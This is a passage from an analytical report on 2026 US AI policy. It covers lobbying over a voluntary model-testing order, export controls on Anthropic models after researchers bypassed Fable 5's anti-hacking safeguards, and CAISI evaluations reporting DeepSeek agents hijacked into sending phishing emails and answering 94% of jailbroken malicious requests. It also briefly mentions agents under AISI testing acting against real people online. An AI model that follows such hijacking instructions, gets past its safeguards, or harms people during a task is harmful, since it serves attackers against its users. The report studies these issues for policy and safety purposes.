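| A future administration could abuse the system | The order would not bind a future administration anyway | Nothing on this point |

On the first argument, the order's text supported the officials, but Sacks had a point about practice. One senior official defended the order by saying that all the companies had agreed to abide by it. But if every rival has promised to hand over its models, a company that refuses will look as if it has something to hide. Mint described the worry that companies would feel they had to seek clearance "for fear of the consequences of proceeding without it".

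Sacks was also right to worry about updates. A model would count if it was good enough at hacking, so once one version had crossed the threshold, the next would probably cross it too, however small the improvement. The officials may have intended to exempt minor updates, but they hadn't written this into the draft.

The argument about a future administration is weaker. Any president can issue a new order, and a hostile one would not need this draft to start from. Even so, a president might find it easier to make testing compulsory if the benchmark already existed and companies were used to running it.

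The argument about China depends on how much a delay matters. Sacks said in June that America was only six to nine months ahead. If so, a three-month wait would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day wait a ninth to a sixth. But a company can keep training its next model while the NSA has the finished one, so delaying a release doesn't delay research by the same amount. Sacks also told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government. If they were, the order would have improved safety less, but it would also have burdened the companies less than he feared.

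### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the revised order in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The 90 days in the draft became 30, and agencies would now consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the standards agency that houses CAISI. Under the draft, they would have consulted the agency head directly. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), otherwise differs from the draft only in small edits, such as "United States" for "U.S." The Treasury kept its clearinghouse, and the NSA kept its power to decide which models counted.

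Sacks welcomed the new order and called the shorter period a "game changer", because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vance, thought it was a minor win for the technology industry. He said Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Sacks had an incentive to present the change as large, because he had stopped a presidential signing to get it.

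NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that he also praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. That clause had appeared word for word in the May draft. It is also weaker than he suggested, because it only prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as permission to create a licence. It does not stop the government from requiring one under another law.

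Sacks added that everyone in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in hacking ability. The signed order doesn't contain that limit either, so only an unwritten understanding could have addressed his objection about small updates.

Judging by how long AISI's tests take, a month is probably enough for most of them. Fixing what the testers find is harder to do in that time, because someone has to write each repair and thousands of organisations then have to install it. The order's trusted partners would do some of that work after the 30 days. Officials had at least five weeks' notice of Mythos if they first heard of it in February, and they were still scrambling in April. But knowing that a model exists is much less useful than being able to test it.

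The secrecy of the benchmark may matter more in the long run than the number of days. Outsiders could check the British ministers' April letter against AISI's published figures, but nobody outside the government and the companies will be able to check a summary of NSA results this way. Whoever summarises those results for the president will therefore have more freedom over what to include.

### What each group changed

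Anthropic and the officials who passed on its warnings probably did the most to bring the subject to Trump's attention. Bessent and Wiles took the company's claims seriously, and Vance raised them with the whole industry. Pressure from Trump's own supporters also helped. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing compulsory. The earlier work on a Pentagon framework suggests that a testing policy might have appeared without Mythos, but probably later and with less attention from the Cabinet.

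Officials wrote almost all of the content, and companies influenced it before Sacks's phone call. Industry representatives had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, according to one of Politico's sources, and the draft gave the NSA the final say over which models to cover. They had also asked for a period of 14 days instead of 90, and the signed order set it at 30.

The shorter period is the clearest sign that going directly to Trump mattered. Sacks had asked for it when the drafters briefed him, but they kept the 90 days. After he went to Trump, they cut it to 30. The collapse of the signing may also have made the drafters more willing to listen to the other companies, so the change can't be credited to Sacks alone. But the case for a shorter period hadn't changed in the meantime, and nobody is reported to have produced new evidence for it.

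The effect on timing was small. The order came twelve days later than planned, after disagreements within the administration had already delayed it for weeks.

### Lobbying or a second opinion

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the cancellation as a failure of process. They wrote that the order was about as mild as such a measure could be, yet a few telephone calls were enough to stop it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published after the signing, also said the episode confirmed that technology executives had "astonishing sway" over the White House.

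There are good reasons to hold this view. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he told the drafters one thing and the president another. The industry he spoke for was also divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had supported the general approach, and the companies had reportedly agreed to take part. If Sacks had made his case in a meeting with Kratsios and Cairncross, they could have answered him in front of Trump, and Sacks could have pointed out that their exemption for small updates wasn't in the text.

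But the drafters were mostly thinking about security, and the president also needed to hear from others about the drawbacks of their plan. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves accept that the 90-day period had real disadvantages and that a voluntary scheme could become a model for a compulsory one. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and doubt whether CAISI could have kept up. They also worry that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favour particular companies. An industry source told Axios that a company sharing a model with Washington for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied governments for their own tests. This would have been awkward for Britain, whose whole policy depends on early access.

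A shorter period may have made the scheme more useful. Companies can opt out of a voluntary programme, so a 30-day period could produce more testing than a 90-day one if more companies accept it. Nobody has published figures on how many companies have taken part.

The claim that lobbying overrode the evidence is therefore an exaggeration. No one is reported to have shown Trump a test result that week, and Sacks accepted the main finding about Mythos. Neither side seems to have had the evidence that would have settled the argument: how long agencies need to test a model, how many flaws they would find in each extra month, and how much a delay would cost the developer. The sudden telephone call was a bad way to make the decision, even if the shorter period was reasonable.

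The two sides had not settled their differences by June. Senior officials met almost daily over the summer to discuss possible guardrails (Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, 2026). In October, Trump's new "super intelligence" task force still had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

Within weeks of the signing, the government introduced the compulsory approval that Sacks feared, though not through the voluntary scheme. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic that Axios said amounted to a licensing regime.

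## The June 2026 US order suspending access to two Anthropic models

Lutnick imposed the controls on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. The controls followed a discovery by Amazon researchers, not by a government tester.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few partners for cyber defence, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way round some of those safeguards within about two days. Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so that night it switched both models off for everyone.

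### From Amazon's researchers to the Treasury secretary

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding reached the White House almost by accident. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about it, as researchers normally do when they find a security flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. Axios pointed out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but he had been leading the administration's response to Mythos.

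People familiar with Amazon say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. If so, the order was narrower than his warning, since it covered only one company. Officials may have dropped the wider point, or heard it and disagreed. But the account may be skewed, because Amazon would look better if it had given a general warning than if it had informed on a business partner.

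Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CyberScoop mentions another security researcher who claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may therefore have had information beyond Amazon's report, but what the others told them isn't public.

### What the researchers found

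The researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to point out flaws in software, which its safeguards should have stopped it from doing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic responded on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and at more length in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sacks gave the government's side in a post, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Before the order, Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and asked for her opinion. She published that opinion as Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

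| Who | How they described the finding |
|---|---|
| Sources quoted by Axios | Access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security |
| Sacks | A way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos |
| Anthropic, 12 June | A narrow method that found a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| Anthropic, 30 June | The same, plus code showing how to exploit one flaw |
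| Moussouris | Defensive work that programmers need AI to do |

Anthropic's first version left out the exploit code, the part that most resembles an attack. When the company mentioned it 18 days later, it added that it had tried the same demonstration on at least eight other models and all of them had succeeded, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The description of the flaws as "previously known" was also incomplete. Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used some programs with known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Neither kind of test showed that the method could find unknown flaws in real software.

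Dozens of security experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, arguing that other leading models had the same weakness (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Reuters counted more than 80 signatories. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The signatories knew a great deal about what other models could do, but like the president, they were relying on summaries of what Amazon had found.

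Both sides' main claims could be true. Anthropic sets its safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon method got past only the blocks on those requests. If so, an official could truthfully report that someone had bypassed the safeguards, even though the models had produced nothing dangerous. A president who heard only that report would probably assume that they had produced something dangerous.

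Anthropic had also made its case harder to believe. It had spent two months warning officials about Mythos, and on 10 June Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of such models (Hendrix 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Two days later the company had to persuade the same officials that a gap in the safeguards didn't matter much.

### What the government checked first

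The NSA seems to have looked at the finding before the order. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the NSA to help review it, and that the NSA replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails. There was little time for this review, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and by 1 p.m. on Friday officials were giving Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down.

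AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that some bypasses were probably unavoidable. The important question, which the NSA's answer did not settle, was whether this bypass gave a hacker anything that other models didn't already provide. Nobody is reported to have tested that for the government before Lutnick sent his letter. The officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, which is sensible but doesn't establish what the adversaries would gain.

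The NSA was also not a neutral reviewer. The Washington Post reported that it was one of the agencies that had already been pushing for export controls on Anthropic. Its experts may have judged the bypass fairly, but a second opinion from CAISI would have been more useful.

Officials could reply that they had no time to be certain. If the method did give users access to Mythos's full abilities, attackers would have had another day to find it for every day the model stayed on sale. A demonstration on simple flaws doesn't prove that the method fails on harder ones. This is a good argument for pausing the model while someone ran the comparison, which need not have taken long.

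Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the models' safeguards before release. One person close to the company told Axios that the government "did not object" to the launch, and another told Reuters that the government had approved it. The two accounts differ, and both come from Anthropic's side.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at one o'clock, cited a national security threat and gave no details. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the weakness by the time Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or take the model down.

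### Cause or trigger

Without the finding, officials might have left both models alone. Or they may already have been close to issuing the order, and the finding triggered a decision they would probably have made later for another reason.

The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, which reprints the Post's report, supports the second explanation. Two White House officials said the administration had been considering sanctions for weeks. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos, and officials had approved them. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access and, according to the officials, took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls, but others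 in the administration thought this too drastic. When Amazon's warning arrived, officials saw it as the latest in a series of lapses and decided to ask Trump for authority to act.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic disputes parts of this. A person close to the company said it hadn't withheld any partner's name and had quickly cut off the Korean firm. The same person said the government first threatened export controls on that Friday. A spokesperson said the White House did not raise Chinese access in discussions about Fable 5.

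If the finding was the cause of the order, we would expect officials to have concentrated on Fable 5, whose safeguards were faulty, and to have treated other companies' models with the same weakness the same way. If it was only a trigger, we would expect them to have also restricted Mythos 5 and cared about who was using it.

The inclusion of Mythos 5 supports the trigger explanation. Its users already had the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to withhold, so the bypass gave them nothing new. Officials also told the Post that they would lift the controls once Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5 and accounted for everyone who received Mythos, the second of which is unrelated to Amazon's finding.

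The wording of Lutnick's letter is weaker evidence, because he might have written much the same whatever his reasons. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he described the risk as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That sounds like a worry about who had access, but the export laws he cited are about such uses.

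Other details suggest the finding itself mattered. The government's first demand was that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models. When Amodei called to say the letter would force Anthropic to take them offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). If officials had been worried only about foreign recipients of Mythos, they could have asked Anthropic to cut off those recipients, as it had with the Korean company.

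Neither explanation fully accounts for how the government treated other companies. It recalled no other model, although experts said several had the same weakness. An official told Axios that the others did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. In early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with the government. So officials were probably worried about very capable models in general as well as about Anthropic's conduct.

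On balance, the reporting suggests that the finding was an important trigger for the order rather than its underlying cause. Officials probably wouldn't have turned overnight to a legal power the Commerce Department had never used unless they had already been considering it. But some of them had been holding back, and the finding seems to have ended that disagreement. It also extended the order to Fable 5, which wasn't on sale when the argument about recipients began. Without Amazon's call, the government might have issued a narrower order on foreign access to Mythos, which most of Anthropic's customers would never have noticed.

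This conclusion depends heavily on two anonymous officials, who had good reason to deny shutting down a major product because of one phone call. Herrera and Nolan also write that the NSA wanted controls before Fable 5 came out, but they took this from the Post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Another possibility, based on Sacks's account, is that Anthropic's refusal was the deciding factor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The refusal may well have been the last step before the order, but by their own account the officials were ready to be provoked. Even Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris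 may have angered them, according to an Axios source cited by Fortune (2026).

### Amazon as investor and source

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from those investments (Fortune (2026)). It had a great deal to lose from a warning that damaged Anthropic, so Jassy is unlikely to have invented or inflated the finding to hurt the company. But Amazon also sells computing to governments and businesses that attackers might target. If it had kept quiet and someone had then used the method in a serious attack, it would have shared the blame.

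Jassy could have acted in good faith and still given an inaccurate summary, and outsiders have no record of what he said to compare with the report. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested Anthropic's models (Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). It said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it keeps those discussions private. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, though he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad.

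Jassy's position mattered at least as much as the evidence. Few researchers could have reached the Treasury secretary on the day they decided to report a flaw. If Amazon's team had sent its report to CAISI instead, the staff would probably have asked which other models could do the same thing, because testers routinely look for a baseline. A busy cabinet member who hears about a danger from one of the country's best-known executives has less reason to ask that.

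### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defending software, but the government wanted a change, so Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made further fixes. The heads of the agencies involved then gradually gave their approval.

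CAISI was therefore an important assessor after the suspension order, though the June order on testing had not given it the central role (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Anthropic has an interest in how that view is worded. The summary is compatible with the official's account, since strong safeguards can still have one flaw that the government wants fixed. But the case for the shutdown looks weaker if the original safeguards were that strong.

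On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)), which were American organisations. He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners. The government thus restored Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, before Fable, but only for users it trusted. This again suggests that it cared about who had Mythos. Lutnick publicly explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)), but his explanation included no information about the tests.

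Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only that one method. According to press accounts in June, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible at present. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the models that had found the same flaws and produced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic was right that the finding was minor, the repair can't have made the public much safer. The repair helped more if the government was right, but the public has no government test result that shows this.

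Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and quick warning of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The first criterion is how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker models. Amazon's finding would have scored low on this criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But the companies are writing the scale for flaws in their own products, so officials might reasonably want a government tester to do the scoring.

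## Control over what the US testing centre may publish

In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Later that month, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but outsiders could not look up what the researchers had written. If the original assessment stays secret, an official can reword a test result without the risk that somebody will compare the summary with the original.

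CAISI had published several evaluations of Chinese models before then. The first covered DeepSeek's models, and a cabinet secretary claimed much more about them than the testers had. Anyone could see this because both texts were public.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI's staff ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

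The NIST press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks. It also says one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a simulated environment, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Some of the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.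 DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Commerce secretary Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious in the report. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the report's disclaimer that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". The disclaimer may be standard legal caution, because the release states plainly that DeepSeek lags. But CAISI also called its results preliminary and its measurements limited, and Lutnick mentioned neither.

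### Which American model?

The "American AI" in Lutnick's statement referred to more than one model. CAISI compared DeepSeek with the best American model on capability, but with GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on cost, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Each choice is reasonable, since a price comparison only makes sense between models of similar ability. But a reader who learns that DeepSeek trails in both performance and cost might wrongly think that a customer can get GPT-5's scores at GPT-5-mini's price.

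A third American model gives another picture. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. In December 2025 CAISI printed scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best American model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
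| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. It also beat Opus 4 on three, though once by only half a point. Comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one is a fair way to compare two countries, and CAISI's job included assessing international competition, but it is less helpful to a company that wants a model it can run itself. V3.1 did much worse on both hacking benchmarks, where the best American model solved over 80% more tasks, so "over 20%" understated the gap.

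The cost figure was the weakest of the main results. CAISI used the prices companies charge for access over the internet. According to a critical article on CryptoRank, users can install DeepSeek's models locally, and DeepSeek had just released newer ones at less than half the price. If V3.1's cost had halved, it would have been about 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. The price advantage Lutnick's department advertised was already out of date, or nearly so, although CAISI could hardly have tested models that came out while it was finishing its report, and running a large model locally also costs money.

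### "Adversary AI"

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* said the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In the press release, "adversary" appears in Lutnick's statement and in the list of CAISI's official tasks but not in the findings, so the government had chosen the label before testing began.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. Hartford makes AI models and was defending open science against what he saw as a security scare. His objection counts against the word "adversary" but not against the test results, because a model that follows a stranger's instructions is dangerous to its user even if its makers meant no harm. Still, a company can deal with weak safeguards by adding its own filters or choosing another model,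 whereas hidden sabotage would be a reason to ban the software.

A supporter quoted by Axios said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert. The jailbreaking result supports this, because the gap between 94% and 8% is very large. The 12-times figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often the American agents obeyed. If they obeyed 1% of the time, DeepSeek's agents obeyed 12% of the time, but if they obeyed 5% of the time, DeepSeek's obeyed 60% of the time.

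Because the release was public, readers could correct two mistakes in MeriTalk's article in a few minutes. The article said that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American one, but the release said that the American model cost 35% less, which means DeepSeek's cost about 54% more. The article also said that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American ones on almost every benchmark, but the release compared only the best DeepSeek model with the best American one.

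### Later reports, and how little policy cited them

CAISI's next reports fit Lutnick's message less well. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model so far but behind leading American ones. It also reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, and that few people had downloaded it, whereas the DeepSeek release had emphasised how fast the use of Chinese models was growing.

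In May 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and listed the model's low cost as a key finding. This time CAISI explained how it chose the American model for the price comparison. It ruled out American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

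CAISI had also committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were not public. These are good signs that CAISI's staff were reporting what they found, whichever country the results favoured.

Policies based on these evaluations are hard to find. The government ordered them in the Action Plan, so it had decided to treat Chinese AI as a rival before it had the results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made the clearest political use of them. He cited both DeepSeek evaluations in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, but he was arguing that CAISI should be allowed to keep publishing.

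### The June halt

Budd was responding to a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out the 2 June order on testing. CAISI could continue its internal work.

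The White House had already intervened twice. In April it removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, apparently in part because he had worked at Anthropic (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). In May White House officials made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The halt was part of a dispute over who should test models. Some officials complained that the order's classified benchmark, assigned to the NSA and other security agencies, duplicated CAISI's work. They saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with the administration. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow releases no matter who ran it.

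Both the NSA and CAISI had a good claim. The NSA knows much more than a civilian standards body about how foreign governments attack computer systems. CAISI had tested models for years, had working relationships with the companies and could share its findings with researchers. OpenAI had its own interest in supporting CAISI, since a company might reasonably expect security officials to be quicker to call a model dangerous and delay its release.

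No official gave the newspaper a detailed reason for the secrecy. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. The obvious reason is that a report on models' hacking ability might help attackers choose which model to use, or might reveal something about the classified tests. But this argument is weak for open-weight Chinese models, because attackers can download and test those themselves.

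The Journal's report came out on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Lutnick restricted the model three days later. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested it in the days before, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. It said the results had little influence on the decision. CAISI might not have had a report ready that week even if it had been free to publish one. But without a later report, outsiders still have only the competing accounts from Anthropic, Amazon and anonymous officials.

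### Reports on Chinese models return

On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The officials involved have not explained why they allowed the release. Budd may have influenced them, but the Action Plan also called for such reports. An administration that wants the US to lead in AI also has an interest in publishing evidence that a rival is behind.

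CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was roughly six months behind the best American models overall, and four months behind in hacking. It was more secure than DeepSeek's record would suggest, since none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. An appendix also gives results for American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. So even after the halt, the public could read a government score for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Washington.

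Six days later CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network from AISI's April tests, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Lutnick posted that the report showed Kimi K3 behind America's leading models. That was accurate, but he left out the more worrying result, that Kimi K3 had completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, but anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3.

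AISI and CAISI repeated the caveat that British ministers had dropped from their letter to business: nobody was defending the network.

An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That overlooks the July reports, but it may be true of the months since. In November, the latest news on the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment. The page is incomplete, though, as it didn't list the Kimi K3 study. It described the centre's role as leading "unclassified evaluations", which suggests that the security agencies have kept the classified ones.

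### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the voluntary testing framework by their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers are classified. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework itself is not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

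Keeping the benchmarks secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret, because a company that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the framework's rules on who tests a model, how long they have and who sees the result, especially when the companies being tested have already read a draft. If officials wanted room to change a new scheme, they could have published a first version and revised it.

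The White House still had not released the text in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

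### British testers wait for a US review

Until September, AISI was another source of public test results on American models. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

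Bloomberg called this a change of policy, but the American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The known facts about individual models don't settle which account is right. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, and said that no organisation outside the United States had access. But AISI's director, de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Both facts fit a rule that American testers go first, if they finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release.

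The stated reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding flaws could expose American hospitals and banks to attack if it leaked, and every extra organisation that holds it adds to the risk. AISI's accident in July, when agents under test acted against real people online, might have been a stronger reason, but no official is reported to have mentioned it. However, AISI often finds weaknesses that others miss. Transformer noted in July that the companies' documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credited AISI with several discoveries and CAISI with none.

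Even a short wait could leave AISI no time to test a model before release. This would happen if the American review took the full 30 days allowed by the order and the company released its model straight afterwards. British ministers would then have to rely on what American officials or the company chose to tell them.

By 12 October AISI's access had improved. Narayan, the AI minister, announced that it was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of work with the American government and the companies to "retain access" to models before release. The Indian Express pointed out that he did not list all the models. The only one he named came from Google, which was not one of the companies in the reported request, so the announcement didn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were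 again sending their newest models to AISI first. Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What to keep secret

Keeping tests secret can make them better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored much closer to the American models on the benchmarks its developer had reported than on the ones CAISI kept private, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The details of a working attack should also stay secret, at least until someone has fixed the flaw it exploits.

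Neither argument requires the government to withhold the scores. The July reports gave hacking results for several of the strongest American models without including anything an attacker could copy. A score for an unreleased model is more sensitive, since it may reveal a company's plans or help foreign spies decide what to steal. But that concern no longer applies once the company releases the model, so the testers could publish the score then.

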